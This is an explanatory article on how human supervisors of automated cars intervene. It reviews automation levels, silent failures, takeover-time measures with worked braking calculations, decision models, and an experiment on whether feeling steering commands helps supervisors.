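# Human supervision of autonomous vehicles: what information operators need to intervene in time

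## What a human supervisor of an automated vehicle does

The human supervisor of an automated vehicle watches while software steers, accelerates and brakes, and steps in when the software errs. The supervisor may be the owner of a private car, an employee riding in a test vehicle, or an operator in a remote control room. All of them get information from the traffic scene, which they see directly or through cameras, and from what the vehicle displays about its own operation. Engineers can design that display to mark the objects the software has recognised, announce the next manoeuvre, draw the car's planned path, or show the steering and braking commands.

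An intervention is any action by the supervisor that changes what the vehicle does, from pressing a button to driving by hand. A takeover is an intervention in which the supervisor resumes steering, braking or both. Most research concerns takeovers, because in most cars on sale the driver has no other quick way to correct the automation's mistakes.

### Levels of automation and the people who supervise them

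Engineers and regulators classify driving automation on a six-level scale maintained by SAE International, an association of engineers. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) first lists the tasks that make up driving: steering, controlling speed, detecting and classifying objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users. The levels differ in how much of this work the automation performs and in who must act when it cannot continue. Level 0 has no automation, and Level 5 automation can drive everywhere. Supervisors matter mainly at Levels 2, 3 and 4.

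A Level 2 car steers and controls its speed at the same time, for example by centring itself in the lane while keeping its distance from the car ahead. It detects only some of the things that a driver has to respond to, so the driver must watch continuously for the rest. SAE International's one-page chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), states, "You must constantly supervise these support features." Koopman's *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* points out that the car is not required to warn of a problem, and that the driver is supposed to notice it and prevent the crash. Extra abilities such as stopping at red lights or turning at junctions do not change the level. Manufacturers advertise cars with these abilities as "Level 2+" or "Level 2++", but the driver is still responsible for safety.

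At Level 3 the automation does all the driving under limited conditions, such as motorway traffic jams in good weather, and the user may look away from the road. When the car reaches its limits, it issues a takeover request, a signal for the user to resume control. SAE International expects the automation to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the request. If the user still does not respond, the vehicle may stop in its lane.

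A Level 4 vehicle must also respond to its own failures by coming to a stable stop without human help. In principle nobody has to supervise it, but companies put safety drivers in these vehicles during testing and employ remote operators to help once the vehicles run without them.

*Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*, Tellis's presentation of work by six carmakers, uses one example to show how the driver and the automation divide the work. A car with a traffic-jam assistant is on a straight road when debris falls from a truck. At Level 2, the automation need not recognise the debris, so the driver has to see it and act. A Level 3 system must recognise that the situation is beyond its limits and alert the user early enough for them to take over. A Level 4 system must deal with the debris or find a safe place to stop, and it may refuse to hand over control if doing so would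 be dangerous.

The safety driver of a Level 4 test vehicle does much the same work as the driver of a Level 2 car. Koopman observes that an onlooker could hardly tell the two apart, since both watch the automation and intervene when something goes wrong; the difference is the manufacturer's declared purpose for the technology. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf, in *Considering human/machine interactions*, describe the safety driver as the last layer of defence against the vehicle's errors. They add that as testing succeeds, engineers correct the faults that safety drivers spot easily, so the remaining faults tend to be hard for people to spot.

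Remote operators work in one of two ways. In tele-driving, which SAE International calls remote driving, the operator performs the whole driving task from a distance. In tele-assistance, the operator gives instructions and the vehicle carries them out itself. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) gives the example of telling a vehicle where to go when its own systems cannot decide. A tele-assistance operator resembles a Level 3 user because the work begins when the vehicle detects a difficulty. Other remote staff watch continuously, perhaps several vehicles at once, and their role is closer to a Level 2 driver's.

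All these roles describe what designers expect, and people do not always behave accordingly. SAE International states that a driver who neglects the road is still the driver. Some people also watch the road when their role does not require it. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues put eight professional driving assessors in the back of a converted Renault, at a dummy steering wheel, while a hidden driver imitated a Level 3 system in real Dutch traffic jams. The researchers told the assessors that they need not watch the road while the system was active. The assessors generally watched it anyway, and described intervening on their own initiative to keep traffic flowing. Eight experts on a single outing are weak evidence of how an ordinary owner behaves after a year of commuting, but the study shows that people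 can keep supervising even when told they may look away.

### Supervised driving in late 2026

Practically every carmaker in the world now offers Level 2 systems, according to Christoph Stiller of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, quoted in Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Wo Deutschland beim automatisierten Fahren steht* (2026), a news-agency overview from November. These systems are also taking on more of the driving. Mercedes-Benz is introducing hands-free motorway driving at up to 130 km/h, with automatic lane changes, in Germany and the United States from the end of 2026. It plans to offer assisted driving from starting point to destination in both countries in the first half of 2027. BMW's newest models allow hands-free driving on selected motorways, and in town they recognise red lights and brake for them. The driver must stay attentive when using any of these systems. The Mercedes point-to-point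 system also lets drivers nudge the car through awkward situations, so an intervention need not be a full takeover, according to King (2026) in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*.

Mercedes no longer offers Level 3 driving in the revised S-Class. In February, electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reported that BMW planned to drop its own system with the 7 Series facelift in late April 2026. That system worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h and, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*, cost an extra 6,000 euros. BMW cited limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand. In late November it still cited weak demand but was continuing development, according to Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*. The law is not the main obstacle to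 Level 3. Bazilinskyy and colleagues note that the United Nations regulation for these systems remains in force in more than 50 contracting parties and now permits speeds of up to 130 km/h for cars that can change lanes in an emergency.

Robotaxis, the main use of Level 4, come from a few American and Chinese companies, including Waymo. Only some carry safety staff. Tesla reported more than 380,000 "unsupervised" miles in July 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*) and over one million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). "Unsupervised" here means that no safety monitor sits in the vehicle, but it does not specify what remote staff do.

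As carmakers pull back from Level 3, the typical supervisor in 2026 is the driver of a Level 2 car, which does most of the driving but is not required to alert the driver to its mistakes. The information the car displays when nothing seems wrong is therefore more important than its alarms.

### What the automation can report about its own working

Driving software commonly works in three stages, and each stage produces something that a supervisor could see, hear or feel.

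In the first stage, recognition, cameras, often together with radar and laser sensors, measure the surroundings, and software turns the measurements into a list of objects and their positions, such as cars, pedestrians and red lights. In the decision stage, a planning module uses this list to choose a manoeuvre, such as yielding or changing lanes, and works out a path for the next few seconds. The control stage converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands many times a second.

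When a pedestrian is about to cross in front of the car, the recognition stage should register the pedestrian, the decision stage should plan to slow down and yield, and the control stage should apply the brakes. An engineer could design the car to convey any of this to the supervisor. A detection display marks recognised objects, typically with a coloured box around each one on a screen or the windscreen. A behaviour announcement names the coming manoeuvre in speech, text or vibration, and may add the reason, as in "slowing down, pedestrian ahead". A planned-path display draws where the car intends to go. Control signals are the commands themselves, which the driver can feel as the steering wheel turns or read from a gauge.

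These outputs differ in how far ahead they reach. A brake command concerns only what the car is doing now, while the planned-path display in *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) covered the next three to five seconds. At 50 km/h, or about 14 metres a second, the line on the windscreen extended roughly 40 to 70 metres.

They also differ in the errors they can expose. A mistake at one stage normally passes to the stages after it. If the recognition stage misses the pedestrian, no box appears, the planned path crosses the pedestrian's, and the brakes stay off. If the software recognises the pedestrian but wrongly plans to go first, the box is correct and only the path and the commands look wrong. If the plan is sound but the brakes do not follow it, a supervisor who looks only at boxes and paths will notice nothing wrong until the car fails to slow.

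### Takeover requests and silent failures

Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish takeovers that follow a request from those that drivers initiate themselves. The two place quite different demands on a person. A takeover request signals that something is wrong and that it is time to act, but the user must still find out what is happening and what to do. Researchers measure the takeover time, from the request to the start of manual driving, and compare it with the time budget, which is the time available before the collision or system limit. Requests work for difficulties that the software can detect, and Bazilinskyy and colleagues list roadworks, tunnels, merging lanes and bad weather as examples for Level 3 cars.

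A silent failure is an automation error that triggers no takeover request or warning. The car appears to drive normally while the software's picture of the road, or its plan, no longer fits the actual conditions. Often the error that creates the danger also prevents the warning. For example, software that has not registered a pedestrian cannot warn the supervisor about them, so a louder or better-designed warning sound would not help.

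*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), for example, describes an experiment in which researchers programmed an automated car to follow a path that would take it into the side of a motorcycle unless the driver intervened in time. The driver received no warning. Participants knew that the system was still in development and might detect objects falsely, so they had a general reason for caution, but they did not know when it would fail.

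Silent failures have also killed people on public roads. Wang and colleagues cite the crashes of a Tesla in Florida in 2016 and an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 as cases in which a recognition error led to disaster because the person at the wheel was unaware of the hazard. They argue that silent failures are probably more common than requested takeovers in Level 2 cars, but that research has concentrated on requests. Much of what is known about takeovers therefore comes from the easier situation, in which the car has already alerted the driver to a problem.

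### Situation awareness and being out of the loop

To step in correctly without a prompt, a supervisor needs what psychologists call situation awareness. The usual definition, which Wang and colleagues adopt, has three parts: perceiving the surroundings, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. For example, a driver might see a motorcycle to the left, realise that its path and the car's converge, and expect them to meet in about three seconds unless someone brakes.

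A supervisor has to project what the automation will do, as well as what other road users will do. A driver already knows where they are about to steer, but a supervisor has to use the car's past behaviour or its display to infer where it will go. According to Wang and colleagues, marking objects on the display mainly supports the perception part of situation awareness, while showing the planned manoeuvre supports projection.

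A person who has lost this awareness is "out of the loop", the continuous cycle of watching the road, judging and responding. In the scheme that Tellis presents, a Level 2 driver must never leave this loop, while a Level 3 user may leave it but must stay in a smaller loop of noticing alerts and reacting to them. The car must therefore bring the Level 3 user back into the larger loop before it reaches its limits.

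Supervisors need time to return their full attention to the road. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite on-road research in which drivers needed at least 15 seconds after a takeover before they watched the road ahead as much as in normal manual driving. Koopman says a supervisor whose mind has wandered needs tens of seconds to recover, while an uneventful drive can turn into a fatal crash in five or ten. People who supervise reliable machines often have lapses of attention, so a display for supervisors has to work for someone who is only partly attending to the drive.

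### Which output helps in time

A supervising driver has to watch the road and has little attention to spare for a display that shows everything. Bloomfield and colleagues warn against giving the driver either too much or too little information about the vehicle's actions. Wang and colleagues left the software's confidence scores off their display to avoid showing too much. Designers therefore have to choose which stage's output to show, based on whether it helps a person step in soon enough.

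If an automated car steers towards a motorcycle because it has failed to recognise it, a detection display would show no box around the motorcycle, perhaps for several seconds before the paths cross. The driver would have to notice that the box was missing. A planned-path display would show a line running into the motorcycle, which is easier to spot and interpret. A spoken announcement of "keeping left" would be accurate but might even reassure the driver. A driver with both hands on the steering wheel would clearly feel it move, but only once the car had started to turn. Whether any of these cues comes early enough depends on how long people take to notice it, judge it and act.

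## How intervention timing and takeover performance are measured

To judge whether a supervisor stepped in soon enough, researchers must decide when to start timing, when to stop, and how to rate what the car did afterwards. These choices vary between experiments, so takeover times of three seconds in two papers may refer to different intervals.

### From the request to the first action

Takeover time ends when manual driving starts, but the international standard that defines it, ISO 21959, does not specify what counts as the start. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a systematic review of 100 articles, found two interpretations. Some researchers end the measurement when the driver is physically ready, for example with both hands back on the wheel, while others end it at the first deliberate input. That input is usually defined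 as a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way down.

The threshold affects the measured takeover time. Wang and colleagues required 10 degrees of steering, so a driver who began with a gentle correction would have a later recorded time in their experiment than in most others. Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, timed the press of a "takeover" button. The press shows when the driver agreed to drive, which may be some time before they steer or brake.

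Researchers also time the steps leading up to a takeover. First-glance time runs from the request to the driver's first look at the road, and hands-on time runs from the request until the hands reach the wheel. These times help to locate a delay. A late first glance suggests that the request failed to attract attention, while a long gap between glance and action suggests that the driver was still working out what to do. Neither measure shows that the driver understood the scene. Liang and colleagues' review cites two experiments in which the time to become physically ready hardly changed between scenarios, perhaps because reaching for the wheel is largely a reflex. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, note that eyes on the road and hands on the wheel only weakly predict a safe takeover, although cars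 with driver assistance normally require both.

### The time left, and two meanings of "takeover lead time"

Takeover time alone doesn't show whether a driver intervened early enough, so researchers also report how much time remained before a collision when the driver responded. After a takeover request, this remaining time equals the time budget minus the takeover time. If a car issues its request six seconds before a collision and the driver brakes after 3.5 seconds, the remaining time is 2.5 seconds.

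The term "takeover lead time" has two meanings in this literature. Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, use it for the time budget, which is the interval from the request to the critical event (six seconds in the example). Wan and colleagues do the same. Wang and colleagues, who studied failures without any request, use it for the remaining time (2.5 seconds in the example). The experimenter sets the time budget, whereas the remaining time depends on the driver. The average "takeover lead time" of 1.1 seconds in Wang and colleagues' experiment is therefore the margin that drivers had left when they acted, not the length of a warning.

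Remaining time does not take speed into account, so it cannot show how hard the driver has to brake.

### What each half-second costs

Suppose that a car is travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, which becomes visible 120 metres ahead. If nobody acts, the car will hit it after six seconds. The required deceleration is the constant braking that would stop the car just in time. It equals the square of the closing speed divided by twice the distance left:

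a = v² / 2d

| Braking starts after | Distance left | Remaining time | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 s | 50 m | 2.5 s | 4 m/s² |
| 4.5 s | 30 m | 1.5 s | 6.7 m/s² |
| 5 s | 20 m | 1 s | 10 m/s² |

Braking at 4 m/s² is firm but manageable, and 6.7 m/s² is an emergency stop. Few ordinary cars can reach 10 m/s² even on a dry road, so a driver who waits five seconds in this example will probably crash unless there is room to steer around the obstacle. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) applies the same formula to real traffic and excludes recorded braking above 9.8 m/s² because the signal is suspect.

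The required deceleration rises more steeply the longer the driver waits. Braking at once would take 1.7 m/s², and waiting half a second would raise that to 1.8. Waiting 5 seconds instead of 4.5 raises it from 6.7 to 10. A display that helps drivers brake half a second sooner may therefore prevent a crash in one situation but make no practical difference in another. The formula slightly underestimates the deceleration needed because it assumes that the brakes work fully from the first instant. If they take half a second to reach full force, the car covers up to another 10 metres during that time.

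Time to collision is the distance to an obstacle (d) divided by the closing speed (v), so it assumes that both speeds stay constant. Many researchers record the minimum time to collision during an event and treat a higher value as a better takeover, but this can mislead. A driver who starts braking 50 metres from the obstacle at exactly 4 m/s² stops just short of it, yet the time to collision falls to zero. Wang and Zhou show that time to collision starts to rise only when the deceleration exceeds v²/d, which is twice the deceleration needed to stop in time. To make it rise immediately, the driver in the example would have to brake at more than 8 m/s².

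A high minimum time to collision can be a sign of harsh braking. According to Liang and colleagues' review, Gold and colleagues treated a high minimum as a sign of quality, but Radlmayr and colleagues objected that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly. Required deceleration is also an incomplete measure because it does not account for the option of steering or for a car close behind that may be unable to stop.

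### Success rates and needless interventions

The success rate is the share of dangerous events in which the driver avoids the crash, or at least intervenes before it. It is easy to understand but doesn't show how much time the driver had to spare. In the example, drivers who brake after 3.5 and 4.5 seconds can both succeed.

Definitions of success also vary. Wang and colleagues counted a takeover as successful if the driver steered or braked past the threshold before the collision. The simulator then skipped the rest of the event, so the experiment did not test whether the action would have prevented the collision. By contrast, a Japanese experiment on lane changes required drivers to complete the manoeuvre without crashing or crossing a yellow line.

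A success rate means little without a count of needless interventions, because someone who took over every few seconds would catch every failure but get no use from the automation. Wang and colleagues counted "error takeovers", which were takeovers outside the roughly ten-second period around each planned failure. This works in a simulator because the experimenter knows when the failures occur. Needless interventions are much harder to identify on the road, since nobody knows what the car would have done if the driver had left it alone.

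### Starting the clock without a request

In a silent failure, such as the one in the motorcycle experiment in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, the automation issues no takeover request, so researchers have to time the intervention from another starting point.

One option is to start timing when the hazard, or a clue to it, first becomes visible, as Wang and colleagues did. The drawback is that the car may still respond to the hazard itself. A supervisor who sees an obstacle 120 metres ahead may reasonably expect the car to brake and wait a few seconds to find out, but this method counts that wait as slowness.

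Timing can also start when the automation begins to go wrong, which suits steering faults because the car visibly leaves its path. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* grades such faults by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. This gives every failure a time budget, even if there is no warning. The experimenters varied this budget widely so that participants could not get used to a few failures.

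Drivers notice malfunctions through different cues. In one simulator scenario in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a Level 2 car braked for no reason while giving a visual and audible collision warning. Of 32 drivers, 26 said the warning made them realise they had to intervene. Four realised this only when they felt the car brake, and two never did. Nine of the 32 did not move their right foot. Even with a warning, a single starting point for timing interventions would not have suited every driver.

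On public roads, researchers cannot choose when the assistance fails, so Wang and Zhou set time zero at the moment the car's log shows it switching off and examined the seconds before and after. They collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models. Each 20-second recording combines road video with data on the car's motion, the driver's inputs and the state of the assistance. The recording equipment ran openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, but in about two-thirds of the recordings openpilot only logged data while the manufacturer's own system drove.

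Many of these takeovers had nothing to do with danger, because drivers also switch off the assistance to turn. Wang and Zhou excluded turns, lane changes and stops at red lights or stop signs, leaving 6,206 takeovers in which the car continued along its lane or behind another vehicle. In 65.6% of those that involved braking or steering, the driver started to act before the assistance switched off. The median gap was 0.08 seconds. This gap does not measure reaction time, because pressing the brake often switches the assistance off. Wang and Zhou call it the "intervention lead time", which adds a third meaning to the already confusing term "lead time".

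Measuring only up to the moment of takeover would miss the most dangerous part of many events. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. Wang and Zhou estimate that half of the closing conflicts took more than about two seconds to resolve, and about a quarter took more than five.

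Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 safety-critical cases. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. In 97 of those, the video clearly showed the vehicle ahead, but the recorded data omitted it, registered it late or did not match the video. The data do not show what the manufacturer's system itself had recognised, so these are only possible recognition failures.

Researchers can time any takeover from the logged switch-off, because every takeover has one. But the switch-off comes late in the process, so it cannot show when the danger became visible or how long the driver took to notice it. A better display would shorten these earlier delays.

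### How long people take

The average takeover time after a request is 2.72 seconds, according to a meta-analysis of 520 cases by Zhang and colleagues, cited in Liang and colleagues' review. Study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Takeover times also vary widely between individuals within a study, with a long tail of slow responses. Wang and Zhou cite work by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent.

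Drivers take over more slowly in heavier traffic. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, tabulated in the review, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic, 3.32 in medium traffic and 3.52 in dense traffic, presumably because they needed longer to check whether the next lane was free. A phone conversation added less, between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds for the same age group.

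The average understates the risk for slower drivers. In the worked example, where the request comes six seconds before the obstacle, a driver who responded in the average 3.52 seconds would have a comfortable margin and need to brake at about 4 m/s². A driver one standard deviation slower would start braking after 4.7 seconds, with 26 metres left, and would need to make an emergency stop at almost 8 m/s².

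Evidence on age is mixed. Körber and colleagues found no significant difference between younger and older drivers. Li and colleagues, whose participants were reading when the takeover request came, recorded averages of 3.61 seconds for younger drivers and 4.33 for older ones. The tasks may explain part of the discrepancy, because reading takes a driver's eyes off the road, unlike the phone conversation in Körber's study.

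Doing another task while the car drives itself generally lengthens takeover time, especially if the task is demanding, but the effect may not show up in that measure. Wan and colleagues compared watching videos with reading news and sending messages. The type of task changed drivers' pupil size and eye movements before the takeover request, but made no significant difference to how soon they pressed the takeover button. The analysis covered only 27 people, so it could have missed a small effect, and drivers can press a button with little understanding of the road.

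People take over faster when the situation is more urgent. Gold and colleagues recorded average takeover times of 2.10 seconds with a five-second time budget and 2.89 seconds with a seven-second budget. Takeover time therefore depends partly on the time budget, so designers cannot assume that a result measured under one budget will hold under another.

Takeovers in real cars look much quicker than those in simulators. In their review, Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from figures that Favarò and colleagues compiled on 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. That is less than half the average in the research literature. But part of the gap may arise because manufacturers' test vehicles usually carry trained safety drivers who are already watching the road, while many experimental participants are busy with something else when the request arrives.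 Ordinary owners may well be more like the experimental participants.

### How much time to allow

Experimenters commonly use a time budget of seven seconds, but Gold and colleagues found that drivers had low situation awareness with that budget, and Eriksson and Stanton concluded that most drivers might need longer in real takeovers. The recommendations in Liang and colleagues' review range from 5 to 15 seconds. Subtracting the observed takeover times, which averaged 2.65 seconds in those studies, from these budgets leaves an average buffer of 6 seconds. This suggests that most of a good time budget comes after the driver's first input, when they still have to complete the manoeuvre.

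These recommendations are weaker than they look, because in eight of the eleven experiments that the review tabulates, the recommended time budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. Such an experiment can show, for example, that seven seconds is better than four, but not that seven is enough. Wan and Wu tested a wider range, from 3 to 60 seconds, and judged 10 seconds acceptable.

The review proposes that takeover performance follows an inverted U. It improves as the time budget grows, levels off, and then slowly declines because drivers take a very early request for a false alarm or find it annoying. This is a qualitative pattern that still needs measuring, and the peak probably depends on the driver and the situation. The review suggests that cars should predict each driver's takeover time and add a suitable buffer. A car can do neither in a silent failure, because it does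 not detect that it needs to hand over.

A driver who has been doing something else needs still more time to regain an understanding of the traffic. Sato's *Human Factors Research on the Transition from Automated to Manual driving* describes a simulator test of this by SIP-adus, Japan's national research programme on automated driving. Thirty participants played Tetris while a Level 3 car drove along a motorway. The car then asked them to watch the road, and later to take over. They had to read the signs and change into the lane for Tokyo by hand. The researchers set the watching period to 0, 5, 10, 20 or 55 seconds.

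The share of time that participants spent looking ahead rose for roughly 5 to 20 seconds after the request to watch. It settled before the takeover, at about 70%, only when participants had 55 seconds. The 55-second condition was also the only automated one in which participants changed lanes about as successfully as in manual driving. The experiment tested no intervals between 20 and 55 seconds, so the time people need could lie anywhere in that range. The task was a planned lane change, which requires a wide view of the surrounding traffic. Stopping for an obstacle straight ahead may take less preparation.

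Sato notes that the United Nations regulation for Level 3 lane-keeping systems lets the car begin its emergency stopping manoeuvre ten seconds after an unanswered takeover request. That is long enough for nearly everyone to grasp the wheel, but the Japanese results suggest it is too short for a distracted driver to regain a full understanding of busy traffic.

### How people decide to act

Takeover times vary partly because people do not respond at a fixed delay after a hazard appears. Evidence-accumulation models, which psychologists developed for simple laboratory decisions, offer a more detailed account. They treat a decision as a running total of evidence. The total fluctuates at random but tends to grow, and the person acts when it reaches a boundary. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, reviewed 28 publications that apply these models to traffic. In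 the commonest version, the total D changes in each short time step dt by

dD = m dt + σ dW

Here m, called the drift, is the strength of the evidence at that moment, and σ dW is random noise. A higher boundary represents a more cautious person, who decides more slowly but makes fewer mistakes. Modellers can also add a delay for seeing the hazard and moving the foot. The model needs one boundary to predict when a driver will brake and two to predict whether the driver will brake or steer.

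In traffic, the evidence changes from moment to moment, whereas in most laboratory tasks it stays constant. For braking, modellers usually base the evidence on looming, the rate at which an object ahead expands in the driver's view. A simple measure of looming is one divided by the time to collision. In the worked example, this measure rises from 0.17 per second when the obstacle appears to 0.4 after 3.5 seconds and 1 after five seconds.

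Suppose, as a simplification, that there is no noise or extra delay and that the driver brakes when the total reaches 1. After t seconds the total is ln(6/(6 − t)), which reaches 1 at 3.8 seconds. The driver then has 44 metres left and must brake at 4.5 m/s². If the driver is only half attending, so that looming counts for half as much, the total reaches 1 at 5.2 seconds, with 16 metres left, and the car can no longer stop in time. The boundary of 1 is invented, but the effect of inattention has some support. Svärd and colleagues, whose work Bontje and colleagues review, modelled real crashes and near-crashes more accurately when they gave looming less weight during glances away from the road.

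Looming is weak while there is still plenty of time, so a driver who relies on it alone will tend to act late. The model suggests that a display could help by adding to the driver's evidence before looming becomes strong. Pekkanen and colleagues found a similar effect in pedestrians, for whom a signal on an approaching car that was giving way worked like a fixed addition to the evidence that it was safe to cross. A line on the windscreen that runs through an obstacle might do the same for a supervisor. However, supervisors also need evidence that the car is not going to deal with the hazard itself, and those who trust the car may need more of it.

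Several comparisons in Bontje and colleagues' review favour accumulation models over a fixed reaction time or a simple threshold, but Xue and colleagues found that an ordinary statistical regression fitted brake timing better than the accumulation model did. An early model by Markkula matched braking behind slowing vehicles but predicted braking too soon behind stationary ones, which is a reason not to take the calculation above literally. Most of the models have not been tested on data other than those they were fitted to, and 23 of the 28 publications share an author with the review.

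The review also excludes takeovers from automation, so its conclusions can't be applied directly to supervisors. In *Threshold versus Accumulator Frameworks of Manual Steering and Automation Takeover Initiation*, Goodridge, Billington and colleagues (2021) designed a takeover experiment in which 50 drivers faced silent steering failures of varying severity, alongside two experiments on manual steering. In a later publication on manual steering, Goodridge and colleagues found that when drivers began a correction depended on how fast the error was growing, which accumulation predicts but a fixed threshold does not.

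Wang and Zhou studied takeovers on the road. They fitted a braking model to what drivers did after taking over, then used it to estimate how much looming a human driver would have allowed in the seconds before the takeover. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car exceeded that level. For each extra 0.01 per second of looming, the odds that the driver would switch off the automation in the next quarter of a second rose by about 20%. Adding this measure improved takeover predictions only slightly, but the direction of the effect is consistent with supervisors stepping in when the car closes a gap in a way they would not.

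### When a fast takeover is a bad one

Takeover time doesn't show how well a driver responds. A driver who brakes hard as soon as an alarm sounds will have an excellent takeover time, but may cause a crash with the car behind. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) measured speed and quality separately in 466 simulator takeovers by 57 drivers. Situation awareness helped to predict how quickly drivers responded, particularly in their most reflexive actions. The quality of the takeover depended more on spare capacity, the driver's ability minus the demands of the situation. An alarm that startles drivers into acting sooner may therefore not help them handle the situation any better.

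*Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) shows how far measures of takeover performance can diverge. Drivers who received a cue three seconds before the audible request took over 2.12 seconds after the request on average, compared with 3.78 seconds for those who received sound alone. But they also strayed furthest sideways, and three of the eight crashed. The groups were too small to establish whether the early cue helped or harmed drivers. The ranking also depends on when timing starts. If the researchers had timed from the early cue, this group would have averaged 5.12 seconds and been the slowest instead of the quickest.

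Researchers assess takeover quality by measuring the driving that follows, including lane position, steering movements, speed and the hardest braking. Liang and colleagues' review found 38 indicators of takeover outcomes and no agreed standard for combining them. The choice of measurement period also matters. Gruden and colleagues combined data from two simulator experiments and found that steering and speed took eight to ten seconds to settle after a takeover, while heart rate and skin conductance took longer. The time budgets in the studies they reviewed averaged six seconds, so drivers often meet the hazard before their driving has settled.

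Gruden and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which about a quarter of drivers spent more than ten seconds of every minute outside their lane for over five minutes after taking over. They also describe an earlier experiment of their own in which some drivers braked but did nothing else to avoid the collision. Those drivers could have scored as well on takeover time alone as the ones who braked and steered clear.

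## Showing the supervisor steering, throttle and brake commands

A supervisor can feel control signals through the steering wheel or read them from a gauge, but the signals show only what the car will do in the next moment. How useful they are depends on what the supervisor can do in that time and on whether the signals look different when the car is making a mistake.

### Why a command gives early notice

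A car takes time to respond to a command. Turning the front wheels accelerates the car sideways, which builds up sideways speed and then changes the car's position. At a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s², the car has moved about 12 centimetres after half a second and 50 centimetres after one second. A driver watching the lane markings may therefore not notice a problem until some time after a driver holding the wheel would have felt it turn.

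Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024), in *Embodied Supervision*, worked out this advantage mathematically for a system much simpler than a car. An operator uses a joystick to make a cursor follow a moving target, and a supervisor tries to infer where the target is. Let r be the target's position, y the cursor's position and u the joystick command, which sets the cursor's speed. McRuer's crossover model, a long-established description of how people track moving things, has the operator push the joystick in proportion to the gap between target and cursor:

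u = Kp (r − y)

The gain Kp expresses how strongly the operator reacts to a given gap. A supervisor who sees only the cursor has to assume that it is close to the target, so their best estimate of r is simply y. A supervisor who also knows u can rearrange the equation:

r = u/Kp + y

If the target moves steadily at 10 centimetres a second and Kp is 4.3 per second, as in the simulation, the operator commands the cursor to match the target's speed only when the cursor trails by 10/4.3, or 2.3 centimetres. A supervisor who judges the target's position from the cursor alone is therefore wrong by 2.3 centimetres, and adding u/Kp corrects the error exactly. The target covers that distance in 0.23 seconds, which is how far ahead of the cursor the command lets the supervisor see.

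People do not react instantly, so the model also gives the operator a delay of 0.14 seconds. The command then reflects the gap as it was 0.14 seconds earlier, and the supervisor's estimate becomes

u(t)/Kp + y(t) = r(t − 0.14) + y(t) − y(t − 0.14)

This estimate is the target's position 0.14 seconds ago plus the distance the cursor has moved since. It is exact if the target has moved equally far in that time, as it does at a steady speed. It is wrong when the target speeds up, slows down or turns, because the cursor has not yet followed, and a change of course is what a supervisor most wants to know about. In a simulation with an irregularly moving target, adding the command to the cursor reduced the root-mean-square error by about 30%, from 0.6645 to 0.4629.

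The supervisor needs some sense of the gain to use the command, which is presumably easier for someone who has done the operator's job. In this system the command is the same as the cursor's speed, so a supervisor who could judge that speed perfectly would learn nothing new from seeing the command. Any practical benefit must come from people perceiving a command more easily than the motion it causes. Showing the command should help more in a car, because the car's position in the lane lags further behind the steering.

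### Feeling a command and seeing it

Gilbert and colleagues then tested whether people can use the extra signal. They built two stations, each with a screen and a joystick on a sliding rail. A human operator at one station stood in for the automation and followed a single target. Ten participants aged 20 to 26 acted as supervisors at the other. They saw the operator's cursor and three moving targets, and pressed a key to show which target they thought the operator was following. The operator's target changed occasionally, but only when two targets were close together and moving at similar speeds.

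Each participant supervised in 90-second trials under three conditions. In one, their joystick stayed still and they relied only on the screen. In the other two, a bar connected their joystick to the operator's so that the two moved together, and participants either watched their joystick or rested a hand on it.

| Access to the command | Time on the correct target | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
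| None | 86.6% | 0.61 s |
| Seen | 84.7% | 0.56 s |
| Felt | 88.3% | 0.49 s |

The researchers reported only one statistically significant pairwise difference, which was in accuracy between feeling the joystick and seeing it. The comparison that matters most to a designer is between feeling the command and having no information about it. That difference was 1.7 percentage points and could be due to chance. The researchers reported no significant result for the delays.

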